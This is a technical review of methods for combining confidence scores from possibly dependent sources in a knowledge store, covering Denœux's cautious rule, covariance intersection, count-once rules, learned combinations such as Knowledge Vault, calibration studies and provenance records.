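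Repeats can also raise the maximum when their scores vary. If a language model reads one document ten times and its scores vary evenly between 0.5 and 0.9, the highest of the ten will average 0.86, while a single reading averages 0.70. Rereading raises the confidence more slowly than under noisy-OR, and never above 0.9.

### The cautious rule

Denœux extended the maximum to Dempster and Shafer's theory of evidence, in which a source can also support a set of answers, such as "London or Rome". The *weight* of a simple piece of evidence is the share of belief it leaves uncommitted, so the encyclopedia's support for London at 0.7 has a weight of 0.3. Dempster's rule multiplies the weights, which gives the encyclopedia and the museum a combined support of 0.91. Denœux's *cautious rule* keeps the smaller weight, so the support stays at 0.7. The argument for this rule is that the combined belief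 should be at least as informative as each source, and otherwise as uninformative as possible.

For more complicated evidence, the cautious rule works in three steps.

1. Break each source's evidence into simple pieces, one for each set of answers.
2. For each set, keep the smaller of the two weights.
3. Combine the remaining pieces with Dempster's rule.

Rival answers therefore still compete. Suppose ten copies of one report support London and a single report supports Paris, each with confidence 0.7. Dempster's rule gives London more than 0.9999, while the rescaled cautious rule gives each city 0.41 and leaves 0.18 uncommitted.

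The cautious rule avoids counting shared evidence twice, but it can also discard independent evidence. Suppose an encyclopedia relies on a parish register (support 0.5) and a letter (0.4), and a museum relies on the same register and a diary (0.2). Their weights are 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so their supports are 0.7 and 0.6. Dempster's rule counts the register twice and gives 0.88. Counting each document once gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.76. The cautious rule gives 0.70, because it counts the register once but drops the diary.

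The name "cautious rule" is slightly misleading, since the rule can also assign more belief than Dempster's. In one of Denœux's examples, translated into cities, one source assigns 0.3 to "Paris or London" and 0.5 to "London or Rome". Another assigns 0.3 to London and 0.4 to "London or Rome". Dempster's rule gives London alone 0.42, and the cautious rule gives it 0.60. The first source's two sets overlap in London, but it assigns nothing to London alone, so breaking up its evidence produces a weight above 1 for London. Under Dempster's rule, that weight offsets later evidence for London. The cautious rule keeps the smaller of the two sources' weights, which removes the offset. Denœux expects such cases to be uncommon, because most evidence in practice has no weights above 1.

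### Learning a degree of independence

Chebbah, Martin and Ben Yaghlane (2015), in *Combining partially independent belief functions*, look for a middle way. They estimate a degree of independence γ between 0 and 1 and use

combined belief = γ × (result of multiplying) + (1 − γ) × (result of the cautious rule).

With γ = 0.6, the encyclopedia and the museum at 0.7 come to 0.6 × 0.91 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.83.

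To estimate γ, the researchers imagine two doctors who diagnose the same patients. A program sorts each doctor's patients into groups with similar diagnoses and matches one doctor's groups to the other's. The more patients the matched groups have in common, the more dependent the doctors are judged to be. The method has a serious flaw. Two excellent doctors will also produce matching groups and be judged dependent, because the method measures overall agreement instead of agreement given the truth. The copy detectors of the previous section avoid this mistake by giving most weight to shared false values.

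With more than two sources, the method applies the highest degree of independence found in any pair to the whole group. If nine sources are copies and one is independent, it can treat all ten as largely independent. Chebbah and colleagues lacked real data, so they tested the method only on randomly generated beliefs. Two sources generated independently received an average γ of 0.68.

### Covariance intersection

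Some facts are quantities, such as a population or the coordinates of a village. Engineers who track aircraft and vehicles have long combined estimates of this kind without knowing how they are correlated. The usual tool is *covariance intersection*, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published in 1997. For two estimates x₁ and x₂ with variances P₁ and P₂, it computes

1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂,

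x = P × (ωx₁/P₁ + (1 − ω)x₂/P₂),

and chooses ω between 0 and 1 so that the resulting variance is as small as possible. Independent fusion has the same formulas with both weights set to 1. Because the weights here add up to 1, an estimate combined with itself keeps its variance.

Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, combine two estimates with variances of 1 and 4. Treating them as independent would give a combined variance of 0.8. Covariance intersection instead sets the weight ω to 1 and keeps the better estimate unchanged, so for a single number it amounts to the maximum rule.

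The method does better when it combines estimates of several numbers at once. Suppose one source gives a village's latitude with a variance of 1 and its longitude with a variance of 9, and another source has these variances reversed. The method sets ω to one half and gets a variance of 1.8 for each coordinate, compared with 0.9 if the sources were independent. The total variance is still only 3.6, down from 10 for either source alone.

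In return, the stated variance is never too small, whatever the correlation, as long as the input variances aren't too small. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) describes the method as achieving this consistency by being conservative. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues proved in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that no method can give a tighter guarantee for two estimates with completely unknown correlation, though a tighter one may exist for three or more.

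*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends that systems exchange what is new in each measurement where they can, instead of whole estimates that already contain one another's data. It reserves covariance intersection for cases where that isn't enough. Engineers should also keep comparing actual errors with predicted ones, since a persistent gap suggests a correlation they have overlooked. For a fact store, the equivalent of exchanging only what is new would be to pass on individual supports instead of merged scores.

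### The cost of counting each source once

The most common cautious rule in language-model systems is to count each source once. Shao and colleagues worked out what this rule loses when the dependence is known exactly. Their artificial cases have a hidden yes-or-no answer and two sources that are independent given that answer. Each source has its own reading of the answer, which is right with probability a, and issues three reports. Each report gives the opposite of that reading with probability e and otherwise repeats it. The researchers chose a and e so that a single report is right 65 per cent of the time in every case, while the correlation δ between the correctness of two reports from one source varies from 0 (independent reports) to 1 (pure copies).

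At δ = 0.3, for example, a is 0.749 and e is 0.199. If all three reports from a source agree, their joint likelihood ratio is

(a(1 − e)³ + (1 − a)e³) / ((1 − a)(1 − e)³ + ae³) = 2.87.

A single report has a likelihood ratio of 0.65/0.35 = 1.86, and 1.86 to the power 1.70 is 2.87, so the agreeing source is worth 1.70 independent reports. The effective-number formula in the previous section gives 1.88. The second report adds 0.53 of a report and the third only 0.18. If a source's reports split two to one, the opposing pair cancels and the source is worth exactly one report, however strong the dependence.

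Shao and colleagues then measured the average squared difference between the probability that each rule gives and the exact probability.

| | Independent (δ = 0) | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.6 | Pure copies (δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth of an agreeing source, in independent reports | 3 | 1.70 | 1.27 | 1 |
| Error from counting every report | 0 | 0.0092 | 0.0209 | 0.0296 |
| Error from counting each source's earliest report | 0.0447 | 0.0235 | 0.0117 | 0 |
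| Error from counting each source's majority view | 0.0188 | 0.0052 | 0.0012 | 0 |
| Error from dropping sentences with identical wording | 0.0343 | 0.0258 | 0.0233 | 0.0182 |

Even the exact probabilities have an average squared error of 0.133 against the truth at δ = 0, so counting only the earliest reports adds about a third to the unavoidable error. That rule does better than counting everything at δ = 0.6 but worse at δ = 0.3. The errors of Kohli's nine language models had an average correlation of 0.39, a level at which counting everything would still do better than counting only the earliest reports.

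The majority version also gives each source one vote, but it does much better because it uses all three reports to decide that vote. When a source's reports are split, the earliest one disagrees with the other two a third of the time, and the rule that counts only the earliest report then gives the source's vote to the minority answer. Counting by majority beats counting every report at 0.3, 0.6 and 1, and does worse only when the reports are independent. Much of the loss in the third row therefore comes from ignoring the other two reports, which the cautious view doesn't require.

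Both versions multiply the evidence of the two sources, so neither is fully cautious. That is safe here because the researchers built the sources to be independent, but the people running a fact store would have to establish independence themselves.

### Telling language models to count once

The researchers also gave 2,976 of these cases to four commercial models, with and without an instruction to use only each source's earliest report. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol ran at low reasoning effort, and Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna ran without reasoning. The prompt disclosed the prior, the values of a, e and δ, and which reports shared a source, so the experiment tested only whether models can weigh dependent reports correctly when told which ones share a source.

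Without the instruction, Opus and Sol were within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but three of their combined cases. Haiku gave too much weight to agreement at every level. It treated an agreeing source as 3.9, 2.6, 2.2 and 2.9 independent reports as δ rose, so three pure copies counted almost as much as three independent reports. Luna mostly ignored the reports and repeated the prior in about half its answers. The table shows each model's squared error without and with the instruction.

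| Model | Independent (δ = 0) | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.6 | Pure copies (δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0000 → 0.0441 | 0.0001 → 0.0230 | 0.0000 → 0.0123 | 0.0000 → 0.0000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0000 → 0.0441 | 0.0000 → 0.0230 | 0.0000 → 0.0123 | 0.0000 → 0.0000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.0139 → 0.0434 | 0.0185 → 0.0251 | 0.0221 → 0.0126 | 0.0312 → 0.0010 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.0789 → 0.0648 | 0.0473 → 0.0451 | 0.0426 → 0.0379 | 0.0293 → 0.0263 |

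Opus and Sol followed the instruction perfectly, so their answers had all of the rule's error. Haiku also followed it closely, which increased its error at weak dependence and removed nearly all of it when the reports were copies. Luna hardly followed it. At δ = 0, Luna gave the rule's answer in only one of the 415 cases where that answer differed from the prior. Its error still fell there, because the instruction moved its answers away from the prior. Luna's improvements at the other three levels are small enough to be due to chance.

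A milder note told the models that a copy adds nothing, that different reports from one source may add something, and that they should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. It raised no model's error by more than 0.0002, but it reduced Haiku's error on pure copies by only 0.0027, compared with 0.0302 for the strict instruction. Two older open models needed the strict instruction most. Without it, Qwen2.5-32B treated three pure copies as 3.4 independent reports, and Gemma 3 27B treated them as 5.5.

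These results favour omitting the count-once instruction for a strong model if the store has data on how the reports are related, but most stores don't. A smaller follow-up replaced a, e and δ in the prompt with a verbal description of how strong the dependence was. Opus then came within 0.001 of the exact answer in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435, compared with all 998 for both when the prompt gave the numbers. The follow-up didn't test the count-once instruction, so it doesn't show whether the instruction helps strong models that have to guess the dependence.

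### Lost corroboration and false certainty

Giving no credit to agreement until independence is shown discards some real corroboration. Two archives that recorded a birth separately are better evidence than one, but a store that keeps only the highest confidence score gives their agreement no weight. Defenders of the rule reply that this loss is bounded, whereas overconfidence grows with every copy counted as independent evidence.

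The reply is right about sources whose reports share some error. In Shao's set-up at δ = 0.3, the likelihood ratio of agreeing reports from one source never exceeds a/(1 − a), or 2.98, however many there are. That is equivalent to 1.77 independent reports, so counting the source once undervalues it by at most 0.77 of a report. Counting every report as independent overvalues the source by 1.3 reports after three reports and by 8.2 after ten. But if the reports are independent, counting the source once undervalues it by more with each report, without limit, and the store doesn't know whether they are independent.

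Measured by squared error, counting only the earliest report has a worse worst case than counting every report. With three reports per source, counting only the earliest can add 0.0447 to the error, and counting every report can add 0.0296. With unlimited reports, the same calculation shows that counting only the earliest adds 0.18 when the reports are independent. Counting every report when they are all copies adds only 0.04, because the squared error for a false fact stored at 0.98 is almost the same as for one stored at 0.999996.

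A store that acts on very high confidence needs that distinction. Take a prior of one half and two sources that each issue ten copies of one report. When both sources back a fact, counting every copy gives it a confidence of 0.999996, although 22 per cent of such facts are false. Counting each source once gives 0.775, which is correct. A logarithmic penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the truth, measures this difference. Counting each source once adds at most 0.61 to the average penalty, however many independent reports it ignores. Counting every copy adds more than that once each source has issued six copies, and the penalty keeps rising with each further copy.

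## The case for learning the combination from checked facts

Noisy-OR and the count-once rules both fix in advance how much a second support adds to confidence. The people who run a store can instead measure this if they have checked some of its facts. The Lovelace entry, for example, has one pattern-matcher support at 0.7 and two language-model supports at 0.7 and 0.3. If the store holds 1,000 checked facts with the same combination of supports, and 820 of them are true, the entry gets a confidence of 0.82, with a sampling error of about one percentage point.

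Learning the combination from checked facts doesn't require assuming that the evidence is independent. If the language model often makes the same mistake on two pages, more of the facts with that pattern will be false, and the count will include them. It also doesn't matter what the scores measure. In the Google project, Dong and colleagues found that 93 per cent of the triples one extractor had scored at 0.7 or higher were true, compared with 24 per cent for another extractor.

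Simple counting stops working when there are too many patterns. Ten extractors allow more than a thousand, even without considering scores or the number of pages. Most of those patterns will have few or no checked facts, so their probabilities have to be estimated another way.

### Repeated extractions as draws from an urn

One option is to model how repetition arises. *A Probabilistic Model of Redundancy in Information Extraction* (Downey, Etzioni and Soderland, 2005) does this for programs that search the web for phrases like "cities such as" and collect the names that follow. In the model, each extraction is a random draw, with replacement, from an urn of balls labelled with names. Some names are correct and others are errors, and a name can be on many balls. The model gives the probability that a name is correct if it has come up k times in n draws.

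In the simplest version, every correct name is on the same fraction t of the balls, and every error is on the same fraction e. Bayes' theorem then gives

odds = (number of correct names / number of errors) × (t/e)ᵏ × ((1 − t)/(1 − e))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The first factor is the prior odds. The second covers the draws that produced the name, and the third covers the draws that didn't. The third factor makes sample size matter. As the number of extractions grows, a real city should come up more often, so a low count becomes evidence that the name isn't a real city.

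Suppose there are 1,000 real cities and 1,000 errors, and 80 per cent of extractions are correct. Each city's name then appears on 0.08 per cent of the balls and each error on 0.02 per cent. The table gives the probability that a name belongs to a real city.

| Extractions | Expected count for a city | Expected count for an error | Seen once | Seen 3 times | Seen 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
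| 2,500 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.996 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| Noisy-OR at 0.8, any number | – | – | 0.80 | 0.992 | 0.9997 |

A name that appears three times is almost certainly a city in the small collection. In the large one it is probably an error, because three is much closer to the usual count for an error than for a city. With 50,000 extractions, even a name seen 20 times has only a 9 per cent chance of being a city.

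The result also depends on how often errors repeat. If the wrong fifth of the 10,000 extractions is spread over 100,000 different errors, hardly any error comes up twice, and a name seen three times is correct with a probability above 0.99. If there are only 250 different errors, each comes up exactly as often as a city does. The count then carries no information, and every name has a 0.80 probability of being correct however often it appears. Noisy-OR gives 0.992 after three sightings in all of these cases.

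The full model allows some names to be far more common than others. It also uses separate urns for different extraction rules, so agreement between two rules can count for more than repeated extractions by one rule.

Downey and colleagues compared the urn model with noisy-OR and with *pointwise mutual information*, which measures how much more often a name appears beside a telltale phrase such as "city of" than it would by chance. They used web extractions of cities, countries, films and mayors, and estimated the contents of the urns without hand-labelled examples. They then scored each method on extractions whose truth they knew, using its log likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the correct answers. On average, the urn model's log likelihoods were 15 times closer to the best attainable value than those of the two older methods.

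Noisy-OR does badly on this measure because it uses only the number of times a fact was extracted and the precision of a single extraction. In the invented example with 50,000 extractions, a typical error appears ten times. Noisy-OR gives it a 0.9999999 probability of being true, which incurs a logarithmic penalty of 16. The urn model gives it a probability near zero and incurs almost no penalty.

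When Downey and colleagues trained their model on labelled examples, it did about as well as two general-purpose classifiers, support vector machines and logistic regression, so its advantage is greatest where there are no labels. It also treats the draws as independent, so a thousand copies of one web page count as a thousand draws.

### Knowledge Vault

Google's researchers had plenty of labels and trained a classifier. *Knowledge Vault* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2014) describes a store of 1.6 billion triples, each with a probability. Four systems extracted the triples, one each from running text, page structure, tables, and the annotations that webmasters add for search engines. The researchers computed the probabilities in the following steps.

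1. For each triple, compute two numbers per system: the square root of the number of sources in which the system found the triple, and the average score it gave. A system that missed the triple gets zeros.
2. Label as many triples as possible by looking them up in Freebase.
3. Train a separate classifier for each of 4,469 relations, so that the weight of a table can differ between birthplaces and book authors.
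4. Convert the classifier's output into a probability with a second, much simpler model.

The square root reduces the effect of facts that the web repeats many times, since 100 sources count as 10. The system, the best-known learned one, also had a count-once rule for web domains, so two pages on the same blog site made one source. The researchers called this a very simple solution to the problem of correlated sources and planned to add proper copy detection later.

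They began with logistic regression, which gives each number a fixed weight, but got considerably better results with *boosted decision stumps*. A stump tests one condition, such as whether the text system found the triple in more than nine sources, and raises or lowers the score according to the result. Training adds many stumps one at a time, each chosen to correct the remaining errors. The sum can level off or even fall as sources accumulate, which noisy-OR can't do.

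The labels rest on the *local closed-world assumption*. A triple counts as true if it is in Freebase. If it is missing but Freebase has another value for the same subject and relation, it counts as false. If Freebase has no value for them, the triple gets no label and is left out of training. For example, if Paris is extracted as a person's birthplace, the triple counts as false if Freebase lists only London, and gets no label if Freebase lists no birthplace.

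The last step, *Platt scaling*, fits an S-shaped curve to a separate set of labelled triples:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b)).

Here s is the classifier's score, and a fitting program picks a and b to make the observed labels as probable as possible. With a = 6 and b = −4, for instance, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.80 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.27. Fitting two parameters takes few labels. The curve keeps the triples in the same order as long as a is positive, so it can't repair scores that are in the wrong order. One of Google's table extractors was most accurate at medium confidence, so no rising curve would have fitted its scores.

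Knowledge Vault also estimated a prior for each triple from the rest of Freebase, and these priors had a large effect across the store. For example, the extractors gave a probability of only 0.14 to the claim that the ice hockey player Barry Richter had attended the University of Wisconsin–Madison, because the two sentences behind it supported it only indirectly. The prior raised the probability to 0.61, because Freebase recorded that he was born and raised in Madison.

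| | Triples above 0.7 | Triples above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Extractors alone | 160 million | 100 million |
| Extractors and prior | 324 million | 271 million |

About a third of the 271 million were not yet in Freebase. Of the triples with a predicted probability of 0.9, about 90 per cent were true according to the Freebase labels.

Those labels make the system look somewhat better than it is, because Freebase also supplied the training data and the prior. The researchers therefore had people check a sample of triples from ten relations, and measured the chance that a true triple scores higher than a false one. With human labels instead of Freebase's, this chance fell from 0.943 to 0.843 for the prior alone, but only from 0.872 to 0.852 for the extractors. This suggests that much of the prior's apparent accuracy came from predicting what Freebase contains. The combined system fell from 0.959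 to 0.869 but was still the best of the three.

### Facts with a hundred supports

The companion study, *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion*, used a less flexible method on the same extractions. It treated each pair of an extractor and a web page as a source, estimated each source's accuracy, and combined the sources with a version of the odds rule. The best variant took its starting accuracies from Freebase and excluded sources with too little data.

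The resulting probabilities were fairly well calibrated. Triples with a predicted probability above 0.9 were true 94 per cent of the time, and those between 0.4 and 0.6 were true about 60 per cent of the time. The lowest predictions were too low, since 20 per cent of the triples below 0.1 were true.

Facts with many supports were surprisingly often false. Only 60 per cent of triples with 100 supports were true, and 75 per cent of those with 1,000. Noisy-OR would give a triple with 100 supports a probability above 0.99 even if each support had a confidence of just 0.05. The number of different extractors was a better guide to accuracy than the number of supports. Among triples with equally many supports, those found by at least eight extractors were on average 70 per cent more accurate than those found by one. The method couldn't use this difference because it had merged extractors and pages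 into a single list of sources.

Dong and colleagues then examined 20 triples that had a predicted probability of 1.0 but were false according to Freebase. Eight were real errors, all from one or two extractors making the same mistake on many pages. Ten were correct, but Freebase listed only some of the true values or gave a broader or narrower one, such as "USA" where the extractors found "New York City". In one case Freebase itself was wrong, and one case was hard to judge. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the method was more accurate at the top of the scale than the 94 per cent figure implies, and that shared extraction errors made up most of the remaining errors.

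They also looked at 20 true triples with a predicted probability of 0. In 13 cases, the cause was the method's assumption that each question has one right answer, which is wrong for questions about a person's children or a film's actors. In the other seven, the method had chosen a more general or more specific value.

### Calibration in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work concerns programs that fill gaps in a graph. A *knowledge graph embedding* represents each entity and relation as a list of numbers and uses them to score any possible triple. These models are good at ranking candidates, but their scores aren't probabilities. Yang, Timilsina and Curry (2025), in *KGE Calibrator*, found that 99.1 per cent of one model's scores on a graph of word meanings were below 0.0001. Of the nine standard calibration methods they tried, five damaged the ranking, while Platt scaling left it intact.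 One of the five, isotonic regression, which fits a rising staircase instead of an S-curve, reduced the share of questions with the right answer in first place from 64.6 to 53.0 per cent in one test.

Good calibration is possible for a known set of candidates. Shihab, Tamanna and colleagues (2026), in *BLADE*, trained an embedding model using a language model's judgements of which triples were plausible. They measured the *calibration error*, the average gap between the stated probability and the share of triples that are true. On five graphs it was between 1.1 and 2.5 percentage points, compared with 6.5 to 9.1 for an ordinary embedding model after a simple rescaling. The error was larger when the false candidates were chosen to be near misses, rising on one graph from 1.8 to 3.6 points for their model and from 2.2 to 4.7 for a rival model with Platt scaling. They claim calibration only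 for the kinds of candidates they specified.

Language-model extractors start with less well-calibrated confidence scores. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports calibration errors of 9 to 23 points when five models stated their confidence in single claims from biographies. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) found that scores were also very miscalibrated when they came from asking one model the same thing in several wordings and counting how often its answers agreed.

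Training on checked facts helps here too. In *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had four language models extract facts from 500 documents whose facts people had already annotated. At most 53 per cent of the checkable facts were right. They trained a classifier on features such as the probabilities of the generated words, the model's stated confidence and the position of the fact in the graph. They then ranked the facts extracted by one model, Qwen3.5-27B, by how likely each was to be wrong, and counted the errors among the top 30 per cent (2,608 facts).

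| Ranking | Errors among the top 2,608 facts |
|---|---|
| Extractor's stated confidence | 2,212 |
| A second model's check of each fact against the document | 2,325 |
| Trained classifier | 2,441 |
| Trained classifier that also uses the second model's check | 2,489 |

This tests the order of the scores, not their calibration. The gain over stated confidence is moderate, and checking with a second model gives about half of that gain without any labels. Many pipelines still use hand-picked weights, such as those Bykampadi and colleagues use for explicit, implied and inferred statements. A few hundred checked facts of each type would show whether those weights are right.

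Lin and colleagues also report a result that favours multiplication. In graphs that span several documents, a fact can be wrong because of either entity, the link from an entity to its database entry, or the relation. One model predicted the combination of errors directly, choosing among 37 classes. Another fitted five separate predictors and multiplied their outputs. On new documents, reviews planned with the multiplied version left slightly fewer errors in all four comparisons, by at most 20 out of more than 4,000. All five predictors used the same features, so multiplying was sound if the errors were independent given those features. That condition is easier to satisfy than independence given only whether the fact is true. The predictors covered parts of one fact, not separate supports for it, but the same approach could work for supports.

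### Scarce labels, new extractors and copied falsehoods

Labels are scarce, especially where they are most needed. Google could use Freebase to label only 40 per cent of its triples. Freebase had no birthplace for 71 per cent of the people in it, and the local closed-world assumption drops those people from training. A classifier trained on the well-documented remainder may be wrong about obscure people, who have fewer pages and more namesakes.

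Treating triples missing from the graph as false produces more labels, but they are the wrong ones. *Probability Calibration for Knowledge Graph Embedding Models* (Tabacof and Costabello, 2019) showed that embedding models can be calibrated without any confirmed false triples. But *Evaluating the Calibration of Knowledge Graph Embeddings for Trustworthy Link Prediction* (Safavi, Koutra and Meij, 2020) found that the usual methods work much less well when people look up the missing triples instead of assuming they are false. Under that assumption, the best methods had reduced the error to one or two points.

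The obvious way to measure accuracy is to draw facts at random from the store and check them by hand. About 900 checks are enough to measure an accuracy of 70 per cent to within three percentage points. This is practical for a handful of common patterns but not for thousands of relations. Very high confidence is harder to confirm, since 300 checks without a single error show only that the error rate is probably below 1 per cent.

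A learned combination can also go out of date. Suppose 30 per cent of the extracted facts are true, and facts with a certain pattern of support are true 90 per cent of the time. That pattern multiplies the odds by 21. If the store then draws on a worse part of the web, where only 10 per cent of extracted facts are true, the same pattern gives odds of 21/9, or a probability of 0.70, but the classifier would still report 0.90.

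If only the share of true facts has changed, a small new sample is enough to correct the odds. If a new extractor makes new kinds of errors, the classifier needs new labels, and the change may go unnoticed. Lin and colleagues used language models through a service that offered no dated versions, so the model behind a name could have changed without warning. When they applied their classifiers unchanged to 1,000 further documents, adding the second model's check still improved the results in most comparisons. This was a mild test, because the documents came from the same collection and the extractors were the same. Fixed formulas are no safer, since Noisy-OR at 0.7 per support is also wrong when supports get less reliable, and nobody finds out without checking some facts.

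The main objection for dependent evidence is that a learned combination accounts for dependence only on average. Suppose 1,000 facts each have ten supporting pages. For 900 of them the pages are independent, and 97 per cent of those facts are true. For the other 100 the pages all copy one report, and 30 per cent are true. The classifier gives every fact 0.90, including the copied falsehoods, and this score is calibrated for the group as a whole. The eight shared extraction errors that Google's method scored at 1.0 are real examples of this problem.

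The average still limits the damage. A classifier trained on Google's triples would have learned that a quarter of those with 1,000 supports were false, and would have given such triples a probability near 0.75, where noisy-OR goes to 1. A classifier can also separate the two groups if it has a feature on which they differ. The number of extractors was such a feature in the Google data, as was the number of distinct web domains in Knowledge Vault. In the invented example, a column marking which pages had copied would let the classifier give 0.97 to one group and 0.30 to the other. Without such a column, more labels would only make the estimate of 0.90 more precise.

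## Whether independence can be read from the reports or must be recorded

The four views differ on how to tell which supports are copies. People who want to model the dependence expect to infer it by comparing the reports, while those who withhold credit for agreement want a record of where each report came from. A learned combination can use either kind of information, and multiplying as if the supports were independent uses neither.

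### Two identical reports

For a single fact, you can't tell from the reports alone whether they are independent. Bara proves this with two reports that both support a fact whose prior probability is one half. Each report is right with probability p, and the rule that combines them is given p. The fact has probability p if the second report is a copy of the first, but p²/(p² + (1 − p)²) if the reports are conditionally independent.

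The rule receives the same two reports in both cases, so it has to give the same answer. Any single answer misses at least one of the two correct values by half the distance between them or more. The larger of its two errors is therefore at least

p(1 − p)(2p − 1) / (2(p² + (1 − p)²)).

For reports that are right 70 per cent of the time, the correct values are 0.70 and about 0.845, so the rule errs by at least 0.072 in one of the cases. Picking the answer at random doesn't help, because the average error is still at least 0.072 in one of the cases.

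An error of 0.072 is modest, and with two reports the unavoidable error never exceeds about 0.075, whatever their accuracy. But it grows with the number of reports. Ten identical reports at 0.7 justify a confidence of 0.70 if nine are copies and 0.9998 if all are independent, so any rule that uses only the reports must be wrong by at least 0.15 in one of the two cases. A rule can still be right on average, for example if it is learned from checked facts, but it then overrates facts backed by copies and underrates those backed by independent reports.

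### Wording as a clue

Real reports contain more than a yes or a no, and similar wording is an obvious sign of a common origin. Some systems therefore merge similarly worded reports before counting them. Bara tested this on 200 fictional companies, each with four memos about its quarterly revenue. The memos' errors were independent. A small language model read the memos and had to estimate each company's revenue from figures for three parts of the business.

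The experiment separately varied whether the four reports on a company came from one memo or from all four, and whether the reasons in them were worded alike or differently. In a pilot, asking the model to write in different styles had changed its accuracy, so a program instead replaced the model's reasons with stock text after the model had answered. A second program then grouped the reports by the similarity of their reasons, so that each group would count as one source.

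Changing the wording raised the average number of groups by 1.425, when it should have had no effect. Going from one memo to four should have raised the average by three, but raised it by only 0.040, which could be due to chance. The grouping program wrongly merged 62 per cent of the pairs that came from different memos but were worded alike, and wrongly separated 85 per cent of the pairs that came from one memo but were worded differently. At any other similarity threshold, at least one of these error rates would still have been 85 per cent or higher.

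These results come from one small model, one task and one way of grouping text, with deliberately artificial wording. They show that a change of wording can defeat this method, but not how often it would fail on ordinary wording. The grouping program also did not use the estimates, which give some indication of whether reports share a memo. Bara's calibration data imply that estimates from one memo have a standard deviation of about 38, compared with about 87 for estimates from separate memos, on revenues that average 500. If four reports give unusually close estimates, that is therefore some evidence that they came from a single memo, however they are worded.

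### Patterns over many facts

Copy detection, which looks for shared mistakes, gets around the theorem by comparing two sources over many facts. Suppose two sources each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70 per cent of the time. If they are independent, they agree on 58 per cent of the questions, and the chance that they agree on twenty in a row is about 1 in 50,000. If one copies the other, they agree every time. After twenty agreements in a row, a store can assign the next fact they agree on a confidence of 0.70 instead of 0.845, even though the two reports on that fact look the same whether or not one source copied the other.

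This works because the sources' accuracy is known. Otherwise, the twenty agreements could also come from two independent sources that are nearly always right, so the store has to compare the sources' errors. That requires enough facts that both sources cover, including some known to be false, and most pairs of online bookstores shared too few. The sources' relationship must also be the same across facts. If a museum researches its own biographies but took this one birthplace from an encyclopedia, its other biographies will show no sign of copying.

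Shared extraction errors can look just like copying. The bookstore experiment's factor of 400 for a shared false value assumes a hundred equally likely wrong values. If wrong answers match 42 per cent of the time, as Kim and colleagues found for language models on one set of multiple-choice questions, the factor falls to about 10. Multiple-choice questions offer few wrong answers, so the true factor for extracted facts is probably between 10 and 400. A detector that keeps using 400 would label many independent websites as copiers because the same model had misread them.

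The wrong label may do little harm for the fact in question, since the agreement should be discounted either way, but the remedies differ. If the museum copied the encyclopedia, reading its page again adds nothing. But if one language model misread both pages, a different extractor could read the museum's page correctly, and the museum would count as a second source. A store can tell these cases apart if it records which extractor produced each support, because it can then check whether the shared mistakes disappear when another extractor reads the same pages.

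### What a store has to record

Bara distinguishes four levels of information about a set of reports. The table, whose details are invented, uses the Lovelace entry to show what each level could add.

| What the store has | What it could learn about the entry |
|---|---|
| The reports alone | All three name London |
| Their evidence roots | The encyclopedia and the museum both rely on one parish register |
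| The steps from root to report | The museum's staff worked from the encyclopedia entry, and one language model read both the museum's page and the forum post |
| A model of the dependence | How often that language model makes the same mistake on two pages |

Only the last level determines how much a second source should add to the confidence score. The encyclopedia and the museum are dependent because they used the same parish register, but they may have taken different details from it. The amount the second one adds has to come from checked facts or from an assumption.

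The record also needs to include the language model and its version, because the model can itself be a source. A model told only to paraphrase a document may correct or add to it from what it learned in training. If it does this with two documents, the outputs share an origin that neither document's history shows.

Some current proposals require much less. *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management* (Tzitzikas, Ntarmos and colleagues, 2026) sets out the joint position of a research summit held in Crete in November 2026. Its minimal vocabulary, offered as a starting point, defines the provenance of a remembered item as its source and a time. That record would show the museum's page and the forum post only as two sources with two dates. Tzitzikas and colleagues also want an agent to look up the evidence again whenever an item's confidence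 falls below a threshold. If copies inflate the confidence and keep it above the threshold, the agent will not recheck the evidence.

### A framework from hadith scholarship

*Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) presents a fuller scheme, adapted from a method that Muslim scholars developed for hadith, the reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did. After his death in 632, these reports passed through ever longer chains of people. Scholars attached to each report the names of everyone who had passed it on, and kept biographical records grading each narrator's honesty and precision.

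In Raja's version, a narrator can be a website, a program that downloads pages, a specific version of a language model with a specific prompt, or a person. The store keeps the full chain of narrators for each claim, usually three to five links, and a separate register of their grades. It grades narrators by subject, since a model that is good at dates may be bad at equations.

1. A chain gets the grade of its least reliable narrator.
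2. A chain with a missing step can't be graded above "weak".
3. Agreement can raise a claim's grade only if it comes from independent chains, which means at least that they have no narrator in common. One of the supporting chains must also meet a minimum grade.
4. A separate check compares the claim with what the store already holds. The result and the chain's grade together decide whether the store serves the claim, sends it to a human reviewer or quarantines it.

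The third rule applies the cautious view. Raja doesn't prescribe a formula for combining chains judged independent, but mentions multiplying their chances of error as one option, which gives noisy-OR again.

The first rule is lenient because it rates a chain by its weakest link, which is the highest possible chance that every step succeeded. If four steps each succeed 90 per cent of the time and fail independently, the whole chain succeeds 66 per cent of the time, but the rule rates it at 90 per cent. This leniency does less harm with Raja's broad grades than it would with probabilities, although the proposed database also has a field for a numerical confidence calculated by the same rule.

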